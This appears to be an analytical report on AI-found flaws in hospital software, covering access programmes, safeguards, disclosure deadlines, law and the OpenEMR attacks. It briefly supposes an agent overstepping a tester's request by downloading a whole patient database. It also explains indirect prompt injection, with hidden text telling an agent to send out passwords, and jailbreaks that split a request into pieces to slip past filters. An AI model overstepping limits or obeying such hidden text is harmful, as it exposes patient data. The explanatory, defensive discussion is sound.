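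The curl case includes a record of what earlier tools had done to the same code, and the hospital case does not. Google says that earlier models missed the hospital flaw, so somebody presumably tried them, but that could mean anything from a quick scan to a month of repeated searches. Hospital software has also probably had far less scrutiny than curl, where a flaw that survives for years has escaped many skilled searchers. A flaw in a commercial hospital product may have survived because few people were ever able to look for it.

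Epoch AI's distinction also limits what we can learn from Argon's test scores. CWE-bench measures fixing flaws, and ExploitGym starts from a flaw that someone else has found. ExploitGym's flaws also come from browser engines, operating systems and similar programs, where success depends on detailed reasoning about computer memory. Software that exposes patient data may have a much simpler fault, such as a page that doesn't check who is asking, and an excellent ExploitGym score would not guarantee that a model notices it. Google DeepMind gives a more relevant result for Neon, which scored 51.3% on WebExploitBench against 37.1% for Opus 5.5, but it lists no score there for Argon.

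### False alarms, cost and missed flaws

Google announced one correct report from Argon but did not say how many of its reports were wrong. A hospital or vendor considering Argon would want to know this, because staff may stop reading the reports if most are wrong.

Even a known false alarm rate would not carry over from one product to another. In curl, Mythos Preview reported one real flaw and four false positives, so only a fifth of its reports were right. The maintainers still thought the number of false positives was low. The share of correct reports was small because curl had few flaws left to find. If the same model made four mistakes in a neglected hospital program but also found 36 real flaws, nine tenths of its reports would be right. A model can also reduce false alarms by building a working exploit for each suspected flaw, which proves that the flaw is real. Epoch AI thinks this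 partly explains Mythos Preview's good record. This method is harder to use safely on a live hospital system.

The cost of the finding is also unknown, but Argon's prices allow a rough estimate. Zorz gives an introductory price of $10 per million output tokens, which will later double. At the introductory price, one response of the maximum length would cost $10 and 20 would cost $200, plus a charge for the text the model reads. This estimate leaves out searches that found nothing. If a team generated 20 such responses for each of 100 products and found one critical flaw, the finding would have cost $20,000 for output alone. Wages could easily exceed that, since people have to confirm a flaw and explain it to the vendor.

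The number of flaws that Argon missed is the hardest to estimate, because nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real product. Testers can instead use old versions of software whose flaws later became public, or plant flaws themselves, and count how many the model finds. However, public flaws may have appeared in the model's training data. Popa and Flynn avoided this problem in one test by using Chrome vulnerabilities that Google had never published. A similar test on healthcare software would be more useful to hospitals than another single discovery, because it would give them some idea of how many flaws Argon misses.

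## Who may use the model, and with which safeguards?

The ability to find flaws in hospital software is dual-use, meaning it can help thieves as well as security teams. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier model developers, calls many cyber capabilities "inherently dual-use" and says firms have to weigh the benefits to defenders when they manage the risk.

A hospital's own tester and someone who wants to sell patient records could both ask a model to check whether the hospital's booking site ever shows one patient's appointments to another. The model would do the same work for both, but the tester would then report any flaw to the vendor, while the thief would copy the data. If the model treats everyone who makes this request the same way, it either helps both people or refuses both, so the developer has to know who is asking in order to help only the tester.

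Google had restricted a smaller model for this reason before Argon. TechRepublic's *Google Holds Back Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber as CodeMender Enters Preview* attributes that model's limited release in July to dual-use risk and points to an AI-assisted zero-day exploit that Google documented in May.

### The Fairwind Program

*Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* (Flynn, 2026) announced the Fairwind Program on 2 September 2026. The program gives governments and selected organisations early access to Google's strongest security models, starting with Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber, which members use through the repair agent CodeMender. Flynn, Google's vice president for security and privacy, wrote in the launch post that the program had more than 650 partners. Riley dates the opening to 3 September and says the 650 organisations had signed up since then. Flynn's account suggests that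 Google recruited most of them before the announcement.

Hospitals are among the intended members. Flynn lists healthcare, telecommunications, energy and finance as critical infrastructure, and Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* names healthcare providers as high-priority defenders. We can't tell from this how many hospitals have joined. The two members Riley names, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, are security companies.

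Vendors of hospital software fit Flynn's priority groups less clearly, although only they can patch a flaw in their products. The groups also include "core technology platforms", meaning software that millions of people depend on. A large maker of patient record systems might qualify, but a small company with a few dozen hospital customers would have a weaker case.

According to Google DeepMind, Google checks each applicant's security history and record of ethical operations. Both criteria leave room for judgement. For example, a hospital that has suffered a ransomware attack has a worse security history than one that hasn't, but may need the help more. Organisations apply through their Google Cloud account team. Google DeepMind directs any organisation that is not yet a Cloud customer to instructions for becoming one.

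Members may use the models only for defence and research. The permitted dual-use tasks include authorised attack simulations, reverse engineering and analysing malicious software. Only a member's internal security, incident response or penetration testing staff may have access. They have to log in individually, with a second proof of identity that a fake login page cannot capture, and the member has to keep track of who uses the models. Members may not share or resell access.

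These rules suit a large hospital group with its own security department. A rural hospital may have two technicians for all its IT and pay an outside firm for security. The hospital could not share its access with that firm, which would have to apply separately.

### Argon's release

On 30 September, Google released Argon without cyber guardrails, but only to Fairwind members and its own teams. Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, wrote in the announcement that capabilities at this level called for a phased release. According to Zorz, Google planned to give access next to paying API customers and Google AI Ultra subscribers. It was still adjusting the guardrails for them based on feedback from early testers.

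Kavukcuoglu announced the wider release on 13 October. Google had said that the introductory price would be $2 per million input tokens. According to Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), which quotes a Reuters report, Google was trying to regain ground against OpenAI and Anthropic after months of delays and a change of leadership at its AI laboratory. The company therefore had a strong reason not to keep its best model restricted for long.

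Fairwind members had Argon for 13 days before the public did. In that time a security team could scan its most important systems and report what it found, but a vendor would struggle to write a patch, test it and get it into hundreds of hospitals. Members' more lasting advantage is access to a version without guardrails, which they can ask to prove that a flaw is real by building a working exploit. The public version may refuse that request, so members keep this advantage only as long as its guardrails hold.

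### What the safeguards do

On 30 September, Google said it was strengthening protections against the use of Argon for cyberattacks and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Red teams, which attack a system to find its weaknesses, had tested these protections from inside and outside the company. Zorz reports no results from those tests, so it is hard to judge how well the protections work.

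Separate monitors also watch Argon's reasoning and actions and can stop it. Riley says they step in if the model goes beyond what the user intended. For example, if a tester asks an agent to check whether a hospital database is open to strangers, and the agent finds that it is and starts to download the whole database, a monitor should stop it. But a monitor that looks only for departures from the user's intent wouldn't stop the same download if a thief had asked for it. Protection against the thief has to come from the misuse safeguards, which Google removes for Fairwind members. Zorz doesn't say whether the monitors still run on the members' version.

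Google also said that Argon resists indirect prompt injection better than any model it had released before. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or document for an AI agent to read and obey. A security agent is at risk because it works on websites that an attacker may already control. The attacker could use hidden text to instruct the agent to send them any passwords it has found.

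On 13 October, Dragan and Popa (2026) set out Google's approach to the wider release in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. Google's safety report on Argon, also from October, covers safeguards during training, while the model is answering, and after launch, when Google monitors use and can act against accounts. It evaluates the misuse safeguards in two ways. Coverage tests check, roughly, whether the safeguards catch the full range of harmful requests. Robustness tests check how they handle jailbreaks, which are tricks of wording or context that get a model to do what it would normally refuse. Safeguards can do well on one and badly on the other. For example, a filter might block every plain request for an exploit but miss a request split into ten harmless-looking pieces.

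Google also took part in the US government's voluntary process for access to models before release. A June 2026 executive order called for such access up to 30 days ahead, according to an October analysis on the legal site Lawfare. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but the analysis argues that the government has in practice created a licensing system. Google's participation means that officials could examine the model early, but it doesn't mean that they approved it or had any say over who joined Fairwind.

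### The critical capability level

Google decides how much protection a model needs partly by comparing it with thresholds that its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026 version) calls critical capability levels. At such a level, a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. A model reaches the framework's level for cyberattacks if it provides "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks" to add expected harm on a severe scale. "Uplift" means help beyond what an attacker would have without generative AI.

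Expected harm is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. Suppose a cyberattack on a company serving thousands of hospitals would cost $10 billion, and a new model raises its yearly probability from 1% to 3%. The expected harm rises by $200 million a year, even though an attack remains unlikely in any given year. Nobody can measure these probabilities well, and Google acknowledges that its assessments often involve "some level of subjective analysis".

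Google first runs early warning tests, with an alert threshold set below the critical level so that the alert comes before a model becomes dangerous. If a model reaches that threshold, Google examines it more closely, with outside experts if needed. If the model has reached the critical level, Google has to build safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body has to agree before Google releases the model to outside users.

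Google may skip the full assessment for a low-risk release, such as one to a small number of trusted testers, if the same body accepts the risk. A programme of 650 organisations would be hard to describe as small. The framework requires safeguards against misuse only for outside users, so Google's own teams could use Argon without guardrails whether or not it had reached the cyber level. Background checks and access restrictions would then be the main protection against a dishonest employee.

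The framework also lets Google reason that its own release adds little risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This makes sense for a single release, since an attacker who can already use the rival's model gains little from another. But if every company reasons this way, the least careful one sets the standard for all of them.

Google's models had been approaching the critical level for cyber for some time. In February, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026) called the model the company's most advanced for complex tasks. It had reached the alert threshold but not the critical level, according to ConductAtlas' *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card*, a summary by a service that tracks companies' policy documents.

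Google's safety report on Argon includes the company's own assessment of the model against the cyber level and a section on independent testing. The staged release alone doesn't show whether Argon has reached that level, because Google can restrict a model that is still below it and can release one that has reached it once the safeguards are good enough. In either case, the framework allowed the 13 October release only if Google judged the remaining risk acceptable.

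The level concerns how much a model adds to severe harm overall, so the hospital flaw doesn't settle the matter either. A model could find a critical flaw in one neglected product without much helping people who attack well-defended systems.

### Project Glasswing

Anthropic had set up a similar programme five months before Fairwind. In April 2026 it decided not to release Claude Mythos Preview to the public, because the model could find and exploit vulnerabilities on its own, including some decades old. It gave the model to about 50 partners in Project Glasswing, mostly large technology companies and security firms. On 2 June it added roughly 150 organisations from critical industries, including healthcare, according to *Health systems said to welcome Anthropic cybersecurity collaboration* (2026), a Becker's article reposted on the blog Awesome Capital.

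| | Project Glasswing | Fairwind Program |
|---|---|---|
| Company | Anthropic | Google |
| Start | April 2026 | September 2026 |
| First model | Claude Mythos Preview | Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber |
| Size | About 50 organisations, then some 150 more | More than 650 organisations |
| Healthcare | Part of the June expansion | A priority from the launch |
| Members' names | Anthropic leaves it to members to reveal them | Google has published some |

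The organisations that joined Glasswing in June were largely vendors with many customers. Including them is an efficient way to protect hospitals, because a vendor that finds a flaw in its own product can start on the patch at once, while a hospital has to wait for the vendor.

Glasswing's healthcare members had only a short lead over the public. On 9 June, a week after the expansion, Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use. Its announcement described a model of the same class, with safeguards that sent some requests to a weaker model. Anthropic and Google thus had similar arrangements, with a guarded model for the public and fewer restrictions for vetted defenders.

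### Is a head start worth having?

Flynn argues that restricted access gives defenders an "adaptation window" to strengthen their systems before attackers can use the new abilities. Hospital executives largely agree. Glynn Stanton, who oversees information technology and its security at Yale New Haven Health, told Becker's that hospitals need as much lead time as possible to avoid interrupting patient care. Stanton wanted access to widen gradually, in "expanding concentric circles of trust".

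Sha Edathumparampil, chief digital and information officer of Baptist Health South Florida, was more cautious about what hospitals could do with the time. Finding a flaw helps only if someone fixes it before the ability to exploit it spreads. Hospitals run old software, have limited money for upgrades and are slow to patch because downtime affects care. Flynn says CodeMender can produce a tested patch in minutes instead of weeks. That would help vendors a lot, but hospitals would still have to find a safe time to install the patch.

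Small hospitals may not get any head start, because they have less to offer Glasswing, which looks for expertise and reach. Even large hospitals were unsure of getting a place. Scott Arnold, an executive at Tampa General Hospital, had volunteered the hospital's security chief and was keeping "fingers crossed".

Part of Google's answer is to help such hospitals in other ways. Flynn says that Google's charitable arm has given $36 million to 35 cyber clinics, which offer free, hands-on support to more than 1,250 US hospitals, school districts and utilities. That is less than $29,000 per organisation, and it pays for people's help, not access to Argon. Wiz's Scan for Good offers free scans, and any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with publicly available models. The best answer, though, is probably that small hospitals buy most of their software, so they benefit when their vendors have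 access to Argon. That argument is weaker for flaws in how a hospital has set up its own systems, because no vendor will find those.

Restricted access also lets a few companies decide who counts as a defender. Google chooses Fairwind's members by its own criteria, and applicants have to deal with its cloud business to get in. Anthropic told Becker's that it keeps the names of Glasswing's members private for security reasons. This makes some sense, because thieves could use a public list to choose whose accounts to steal, but the secrecy also makes it hard for outsiders to see whether the selection is fair. Edathumparampil was eager to know whether record system vendors, device makers or hospitals were on the list.

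If access is limited, somebody has to decide who gets it, and the developer knows the model best and can cut off an abuser fastest. Flynn also promises to work with governments, industry and developers of open models as the programme changes. But a rejected hospital still has nobody else to turn to. An independent appeal, or published figures on admissions to the programme by sector, would partly meet this objection without exposing individual members.

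Giving more organisations access makes a leak more likely. Richard Mendola, chief information officer of Johns Hopkins Medicine, understood why AI companies hesitated to add partners. "Tell 150 people a secret," he said. "It's not a secret." If each member had an independent one in 1,000 chance per year of letting an outsider use its access, a programme with 200 members would have about an 18% chance of at least one such leak in a year, and a programme with 650 members would have about a 48% chance.

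The harm from a leak depends on what gets out. Google can close a stolen account, and its rules on individual logins and tracking should help it notice the theft. A stolen copy of the model itself would be far worse, because the thief could remove its safeguards and no one could switch it off. Members don't need a copy to use a model through Google's cloud. The hardest leak for hospitals to deal with may be a list of unpatched flaws. Closing an account would not help, and the list would stay dangerous until every affected hospital had installed the fixes.

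Rivals can also end the head start without any leak. Edathumparampil cited Anthropic's prediction that other companies would have models as capable as Mythos within six to 12 months, possibly without the same safeguards, and argued that vendors and hospitals should hurry because the clock is "now in months, not years". On that view, a temporary head start is still useful as long as defenders use it to fix flaws. Mendola expected the next two years to be among the hardest yet for hospital security, until software makers adopt checks that catch flaws before a product ships.

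## What happens between telling the vendor and protecting hospitals?

After receiving a private report, the vendor has to confirm the flaw, write a patch and announce it. Each hospital that runs its own copy of the software is protected only once it installs the patch, so a delay at any point leaves patients' data exposed.

### The report

The finder sends the vendor a technical description of the flaw, often with a demonstration that it is real. Large software companies employ people to read these reports, but a small maker of hospital software may have only a customer support address, where a warning about a critical flaw can wait behind routine complaints. If the vendor doesn't answer, the finder can ask an outside coordinator, such as CISA, to make contact. *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (Anthropic, 2026) cuts Anthropic's wait before that step from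 30 days to 15.

The vendor's engineers then try to reproduce the flaw. They may fail because the report is poor or because their test system has different settings from the finder's. They may also disagree that the behaviour is a security problem.

AI has made this step harder by increasing the number of reports. Silvanovich (2026) writes in *Policy and Disclosure* that Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, now finds several a week in products where it once found a few a year. A hospital vendor with only a few engineers could not keep up with reports at that rate. Anthropic says it agrees on a pace with a program's maintainers before it sends them a large batch of reports.

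### The patch

Clemens Viernickel, a product director at Google Cloud AI, told analysts that finding a vulnerability now takes minutes to days, while developing, testing and approving a patch takes 20 to 70 days (Constellation Research, *Google Cloud launches AI cybersecurity agent CodeMender*). He was presenting a product meant to shorten that time, and his estimate covers software in general, not hospital software specifically.

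Fix times measured elsewhere suggest that the estimate is reasonable. Project Zero's *reporting transparency* page, updated on 3 November 2026, gives fix times for 57 flaws that the team reported this year. The median is 42 days, and just over half fall between 20 and 70 days. The fastest fix came on the day of the report, and the slowest took 101 days. These figures somewhat understate how long fixes take, because they leave out reports that are still open, including six that had passed their deadline. Most recipients are also large technology companies, such as Apple, Samsung and Microsoft, with far bigger security teams than a typical hospital vendor.

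Patches to clinical software need careful testing, because one that hides an allergy warning on a prescribing screen could hurt someone sooner than the flaw would have. Project Zero (2019) also describes several first attempts at patches that were incomplete or introduced a new vulnerability.

If the flaw is in a component that the vendor bought or downloaded, the component's maker has to fix it first. For example, an imaging vendor that uses a shared library for reading scans might have to wait for the volunteers who maintain it. The vendor then has to build the fix into its own product. Willis (2025), writing for Project Zero, calls the delay between these two steps the "upstream patch gap".

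### The identifier and the advisory

When the patch is ready, the vendor normally publishes an advisory listing the affected versions and what customers should install. The advisory should include a CVE identifier, which some vendors can assign themselves and others must request from an organisation authorised by the CVE Program. CISA often publishes an advisory as well for hospital products in the United States.

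A hospital may still not notice the flaw. Many hospitals rely on scanning tools that compare their software with public databases, and these tools can miss a flaw if its entry doesn't list the affected products. NIST, which runs the National Vulnerability Database, no longer adds such details to every entry promptly. In August 2026 it asked the public how it should change the database to cope with AI, according to *Hacking Healthcare* (2026) from Health-ISAC, the health sector's group for sharing information about security threats. NIST's concerns included the growing number of flaws and AI's ability to combine several flaws with low severity scores into a serious attack. It accepted comments until 13 October, so any redesign will come too late for flaws reported this autumn.

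### Installation

Whoever runs the software has to install the patch. In 2026 BeyondTrust, whose products let technicians control computers remotely, fixed two critical flaws that could let an attacker get past its login checks. The company had secured its cloud customers by 21 April, but customers who ran the software themselves had to install the fix or upgrade. On 8 July, 11 weeks later, Health-ISAC was still passing on the company's call to patch (H-ISAC, 2026). Nearly 2,000 copies of the software were reachable from the internet at the time, though some may already have had the fix.

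A hospital's emergency department never closes, so technicians can't wait for a night when nobody needs the records system, as they could in an office. Before they restart it, staff have to prepare to work on paper, and afterwards someone has to check that orders still reach the laboratory and the pharmacy.

*UPGRADE*, from Galois, a research company developing patching tools for hospitals, describes several other reasons for delay. One hospital may have thousands or even tens of thousands of connected devices from many manufacturers, and a technology department too small to track them all. Medical devices can stay in use for decades, long after the manufacturer has stopped issuing updates or gone out of business. Some patches require staff to turn off a firewall or take a critical system offline, which may be riskier in the short term than leaving the flaw alone. Technicians also know they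 will be blamed if a patch causes an outage, while the attack it would have prevented might never have happened. Galois has a product to promote, but hospital executives Becker's interviewed about Project Glasswing gave similar reasons.

Google's estimate of 20 to 70 days leaves out the time hospitals take to install the patch, and there are few good measurements of it. Even if hospitals install the patch at a steady rate, some will remain unprotected for a long time. If 500 hospitals run a product and each has a 5% chance of installing the patch on any given day, about 107 will still be unprotected after 30 days.

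Hospitals can move much faster when they know what to look for. Their teams were already installing fixes for the Java flaw the day after the federal warning. John Riggi, the American Hospital Association's cybersecurity adviser, described the work as a race to "patch before they hack", Inquisitr reports.

### Disclosure deadlines

Finders set deadlines because vendors often took too long without them. For more than a decade, researchers who later joined Project Zero let vendors decide when to publish. Many fixes took over six months, and some flaws were never fixed. After the team introduced a 90-day limit, one vendor responded 40% faster, according to Project Zero. As of July 2025, 95.5% of the flaws reported under that limit had been fixed before the team published the details.

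When Google announced Argon, Project Zero still followed the rule in its *90+30 policy*. A vendor had 90 days to release a patch. If it met the deadline, the team waited 30 days after the patch before publishing the details, so that users had time to install it. On 13 November the team dropped the 30-day wait. It now publishes the details 90 days after the report, even if no patch exists (Zorz, 2026, *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*).

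Under a separate company-wide policy, Google publishes after 90 days, or when the vendor releases a fix if that is sooner. The Zero Day Initiative, a large programme that the security company TrendAI runs to report flaws to vendors, gives them 120 days under its *Disclosure Policy*. Wiz's *Security Disclosures* page covers flaws that outsiders find in Wiz's own products, so it doesn't set a deadline for a hospital vendor.

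| Finder | Usual deadline in December 2026 | Planned change |
|---|---|---|
| Project Zero | 90 days, with or without a patch | 60 days from 2 February 2027 and 30 days from 3 January 2028 |
| Google's company-wide policy | 90 days, or sooner if a fix is out | – |
| Anthropic | 90 days | From 1 January 2027, 30 days for high and critical flaws and 45 days for others |
| Zero Day Initiative | 120 days | – |

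Silvanovich gives two main reasons for the shorter deadlines. The first is that AI makes an attacker more likely to find the same flaw while the vendor is working on it. Anthropic has also seen more cases of different people finding the same flaw. The second is that AI helps attackers work backwards from a patch to the flaw it fixes, so quickly that Silvanovich treats the delay between patch and attack as roughly zero. Waiting another month to publish the details therefore does little to protect anyone.

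The vendors that Project Zero consulted worried that an immediate change would expose users while vendors were still improving their processes. They also warned that a very short deadline could push engineers to fix flaws with a deadline before more serious flaws without one. Some vendors might stop trying. Project Zero responded by phasing in the change over more than a year.

By the team's own count, between February 2015 and July 2025 vendors fixed 1,629 of 1,927 reported flaws within 90 days and another 238 in a grace period that no longer exists. At that pace, about 15% of flaws would now become public before vendors released a patch. A 30-day deadline would be far harder to meet, since two thirds of the 57 fixes on this year's list took longer than 30 days.

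For hospital software, 30 days looks too short as a general rule. A vendor that needed 70 days would release its patch 40 days after the details became public, and hospitals would only then begin to install it. Under its new policy, Anthropic agrees on a different timetable with the vendor when software is hard to update, for example in critical infrastructure. Project Zero has made rare exceptions for hardware flaws and says it will continue to, but its new policy has no general exception for hospitals.

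People who report flaws don't always enforce their deadlines. Anthropic says some high- and critical-severity flaws it reported are past the 90-day deadline and still unpublished, and it is giving the people responsible another 30 days.

### Which deadline applied to the hospital flaw?

It isn't public which policy governed the hospital flaw. If Google reported it, Google's company-wide policy would probably apply. If Wiz reported it through Scan for Good, that programme's terms would apply. Luttwak and Nagli don't give a number of days in the cases they describe.

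Project Zero probably didn't report the flaw. Since July 2025 it has publicly named the vendor and product about a week after each report, and its list of 3 November includes no hospital software. Big Sleep adopted the same practice but has its own list.

If a 90-day deadline applied and Google told the vendor on the day of the announcement, the deadline would be 29 December 2026. Under the older 90+30 rule, a patch released on the last day would have delayed publication until 28 January 2027. A report to the vendor on 24 September, when Wiz launched Scan for Good, would move the 90-day deadline to 23 December, and one on 1 August would move it to 30 October. By Google's general estimate, a vendor that started work on 30 September would have a patch ready between 20 October and 9 December.

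Details of the flaw could remain unpublished after 29 December without anyone having broken a rule. The finder might have granted an extension, or the vendor might have patched software on its own servers and seen no need for a public advisory.

### Should Google have named the product?

The argument for withholding the product's name is that attackers would otherwise learn where to look. Google had already revealed that an AI model could find the flaw, so an attacker who knew which product was affected could point a similar model at it and expect to find something.

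While the product's name is withheld, hospitals can't check whether they run it. A hospital that knew it ran the product could restrict access to the system from the internet, turn off a function it doesn't need, or watch its logs more closely until the patch arrived. It could also press the vendor for a release date.

Project Zero's early naming is the best precedent for telling hospitals. Its notices also give the report date and the deadline, but no technical details. Willis calls this "an alert, not a blueprint for attackers" and argues that everybody knows complex software has flaws. The notices are mainly meant to warn companies that build the affected software into their own products, so they are ready when the patch comes. In *Google Project Zero Changes Its Disclosure Policy*, Schneier (2025) expressed "mixed feelings" about the practice.

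This precedent is an imperfect fit for the hospital flaw. An attacker learns almost nothing from a notice that someone has reported a flaw in Apple's image software, because skilled people search that software all the time. Few of them may have searched a given hospital product, so naming it would help an attacker more. Willis also concedes that early naming can bring unwelcome attention to vendors whose flaws only they can fix. A vendor that hosts its software for hospitals is in that position.

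Project Zero's older defence of publishing unfixed flaws has a similar limit. The team argued that its reports usually describe only one part of a longer attack, leaving an attacker with a lot of work to do. But it also said that opportunistic attackers wait for flaws that need little extra work, such as mistakes in a program's logic. A web page that shows patient records without checking who is requesting them would have that kind of flaw.

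Keeping the flaw secret protects hospitals less when other people have similar models. Suppose there is a 10% chance each month that an attacker independently finds the flaw. Over three months, the chance is about 27%. If that happened, the hospitals would know less about the flaw than the attacker.

PHP2Shell, the set of flaws in the PHP programming language, partly shows what can happen before systems are protected, because word leaked before the patch came out on 21 October. According to a December postmortem on the technology site TechTarget, many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes. The BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites. By 26 October attackers had broken into decoy servers that a researcher had deliberately left vulnerable, but the trade magazine SC Media UK reported no known mass attacks.

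The PHP case gives some support to naming the affected software. Operators who knew that PHP was affected could protect themselves, and the leak didn't lead to the disaster that many had feared. But that doesn't show the leak was harmless. Attackers had only a short time to use the rumour before the patch was out, whereas a hospital vendor might need two months to release one. Restricting a website for a few days is also much less disruptive for the BBC than restricting patient records is for a hospital. PHP's code is public, which made the rumour more useful to attackers than the name of a closed hospital product would be, though the difference is smaller if attackers can test that product over the internet.

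Google was probably right not to publish the name if no patch or workaround existed on 30 September. The vendor could warn its customers privately, although a warning to hundreds of hospitals may well leak. Once a patch is out, the case for secrecy is weak if hospitals have to install it themselves. Attackers can study the patch, and a hospital that missed the vendor's email needs another way to find out.

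### What the law requires

Three sets of rules could apply to a flaw in hospital software: the US health privacy law HIPAA, the cybersecurity rules that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces for medical devices, and the EU's Cyber Resilience Act.

| Rules | Hospital software covered | Vendor's duties | Hospital's duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIPAA | Any system that holds identifiable patient data in electronic form | If the vendor handles the data for a hospital, protect it and report breaches to the hospital | Assess and reduce security risks, and notify patients of a breach within 60 days of discovering it |
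| FDA device rules | Software that is a medical device or part of one, such as an infusion pump's software | For newer connected devices, monitor for flaws, provide patches and list the software components | None to install patches |
| Cyber Resilience Act | Most software sold in the EU, including patient record systems, but not regulated medical devices | Report flaws that attackers are exploiting, and from December 2027 fix flaws and provide security updates | None |

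A vendor's duties under HIPAA depend on whether it handles patient records. A vendor that hosts the records is a business associate with legal duties of its own, but one that sells a program for the hospital to run and never has access to the records generally isn't covered. Discovering a flaw doesn't by itself oblige anyone to notify patients, because the breach rule applies only after a breach. The long-standing security rule requires hospitals to manage risks but sets no deadline for installing a patch. In January 2025 the health department proposed limits of 15 days for patching critical flaws and 30 days for high-risk ones.

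The FDA's rules apply to connected devices whose makers have applied for authorisation since March 2023, so they don't cover many older devices, including some of the hardest to patch. In 2016, Congress removed administrative software and most patient record systems from the legal definition of a medical device. Imaging software usually counts as a device if it processes or analyses scans, but not if it only stores and sends them.

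According to FDA guidance, medical device manufacturers usually don't need the agency's review for changes that only strengthen security, though they still have to test them. Galois's claim that FDA regulations require a slow and expensive approval process before anyone updates a medical device is therefore too strong.

The Cyber Resilience Act's reporting duty began on 11 September 2026, 19 days before Google's announcement. A vendor must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product. Wider duties, including free security updates and a policy for coordinated disclosure, start on 11 December 2027. The act may not cover software that customers use only as an online service, but other EU security rules can then apply.

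If the hospital flaw was in a patient record or booking system and nobody had exploited it, none of these three rules would clearly have required the vendor to tell hospitals about it in autumn 2026. Hospitals would have had to rely on their contracts or on the vendor's good sense.

### Help for hospitals

The White House launched the Gold Eagle initiative in July 2026 to coordinate work on vulnerabilities. Health-ISAC lists it, alongside projects from companies such as IBM, among several new clearinghouses meant to handle the many flaws that AI models find. A clearinghouse can help with early steps such as combining duplicate reports, but it can't restart a hospital's records system at a safe time. Five groups independently found the NGINX flaws that Wiz disclosed in November, for example, and a small vendor would much rather receive one combined report than five.

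Project Lifeline 250 gives rural hospitals more direct help by connecting them with companies, including Microsoft, Cisco and Zscaler, that provide free services. The White House's Office of the National Cyber Director and the health department launched the pilot in South Carolina on 26 October, according to Geller (2026) in *US launches program to deliver free cybersecurity help to rural hospitals*. Starks (2026) reports in *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* that the companies are to help defend hospital networks, supply backup devices so that care can continue after an attack, and identify and replace risky old equipment.

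Replacing old equipment is especially useful because advice can't get a hospital a patch for a device whose maker has closed. But the pilot covers one state and lasts six months, and the White House office hasn't said what happens afterwards. A hospital that comes to depend on a free monitoring service could lose it in the spring.

The UPGRADE research programme, which the US health research agency ARPA-H announced in 2024, aims to help hospitals install patches. Galois is developing one set of tools under that name. Its software watches a hospital's network and builds a model of how the devices depend on one another, so that technicians can test a patch on the model before installing it on the real system. An AI system searches scattered manuals and vulnerability reports and turns them into repair instructions. For devices that nobody can patch, Galois and a partner company, Kry10, have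 developed a small piece of hardware that sits between the device and the network and blocks dangerous traffic.

These tools suit the problem well, because hospitals delay patches in large part for fear of breaking something. But Galois gives no results from hospitals, so it is unclear how much time the tools save. A model built by watching a network could also miss a connection that staff use only in emergencies, when a patch that broke it would do the most harm.

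## What do other AI-found flaws in medical software show?

Three cases from 2026 include the product names and dates that Google left out of its announcement. The security company AISLE found flaws in OpenEMR, an open-source patient record system. Attackers' AI agents found one in MONAI Label, a tool for medical images, and researchers found one in Java, which runs inside many hospital products. No public information links any of these products to the flaw Google announced.

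### OpenEMR

AISLE began examining OpenEMR's source code with its AI analyser in mid-December 2025 and reported the first flaws to the project in mid-January. In the first three months of 2026 it found 38 flaws that received CVE identifiers, more than half of the security advisories OpenEMR published on GitHub in that period. The best-known earlier audit, by a human team in 2018, found 23 flaws, though in a version of the program eight years older.

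AISLE (2026) called all 38 flaws critical in its press release, but its own list rates three as critical, 15 as high and 20 as medium. Most were simple. Of the 38, 24 were missing or faulty permission checks, like the test-results page that doesn't check whose results it is showing. One of these 24 let an app with permission to see one patient's care team see the care teams of every patient in the system. Two of the three critical flaws were more technical. According to SecurityWeek, an attacker needed a login to use them, but could then copy data from the database and run commands on the server.

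AISLE's system also proposed a fix for every flaw. The company wrote the patch for one of the critical flaws, and OpenEMR's maintainers adapted its proposals in other cases. Most of the fixes came out in version 8.0.0 on 11 February, about four weeks after the first reports, and the rest followed in March. AISLE announced its findings in late April, after all the patches were available.

In December, *Attackers move swiftly to exploit flaws in OpenEMR* (Starks, 2026) and other news reports described attacks on OpenEMR flaws within 24 hours of disclosure. AISLE did not find these flaws. More than 100 new OpenEMR flaws entered the CVE catalogue in November, and VulnCheck, a company that tracks which vulnerabilities attackers use, published many of them in two batches on 8 and 13 November. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege*, by VulnCheck's chief technology officer (Baines,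 2026), lists eight flaws that attackers exploited, six of them new and two from earlier in 2026. None of the eight is on AISLE's list. The CVE numbers are easy to confuse, since AISLE found CVE-2026-24488 and attackers used CVE-2026-124488.

Starks does not say who found the new flaws or whether they used AI, so the attacks can't serve as an example of what happens after AI finds a flaw. They do show how quickly attackers act once flaws in a patient record system become public.

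OpenEMR released version 8.5.0, which protects against the attacks, on 26 October, according to The Hacker News' *Hackers Exploit 10 Veeam and OpenEMR Vulnerabilities in Active Cyberattacks* (2026). Clinics had 13 days to update before VulnCheck published the first batch. VulnCheck then put vulnerable copies of OpenEMR on the internet in seven countries as decoys. The first attacks came on 9 November, and by 27 November the decoys had recorded 1,053. The campaign was smaller than that total suggests, because the attacks came from only 12 internet addresses and 637 of the attacks came in a single spike on 17 November.

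Attackers stole database passwords from the decoys and installed backdoors. Baines's figures don't show whether the same people got into any real clinic's systems. They also can't show when the attacks began, because VulnCheck seems to have set up the decoys only after it published the flaws. An attacker who had studied the October patch could have started two weeks earlier.

Five of the eight flaws had critical scores, two had high scores and one had a medium score of 6.5. The medium flaw was used in 36 attacks, while a critical one with a score of 9.1 was used in six. Another 56 attacks used a flaw that had been in the US vulnerability database since 24 February, as NVD's *CVE-2026-24849* (2026) records. A hospital that installs patches strictly in order of severity would have delayed patching the medium flaw, even though attackers were using it.

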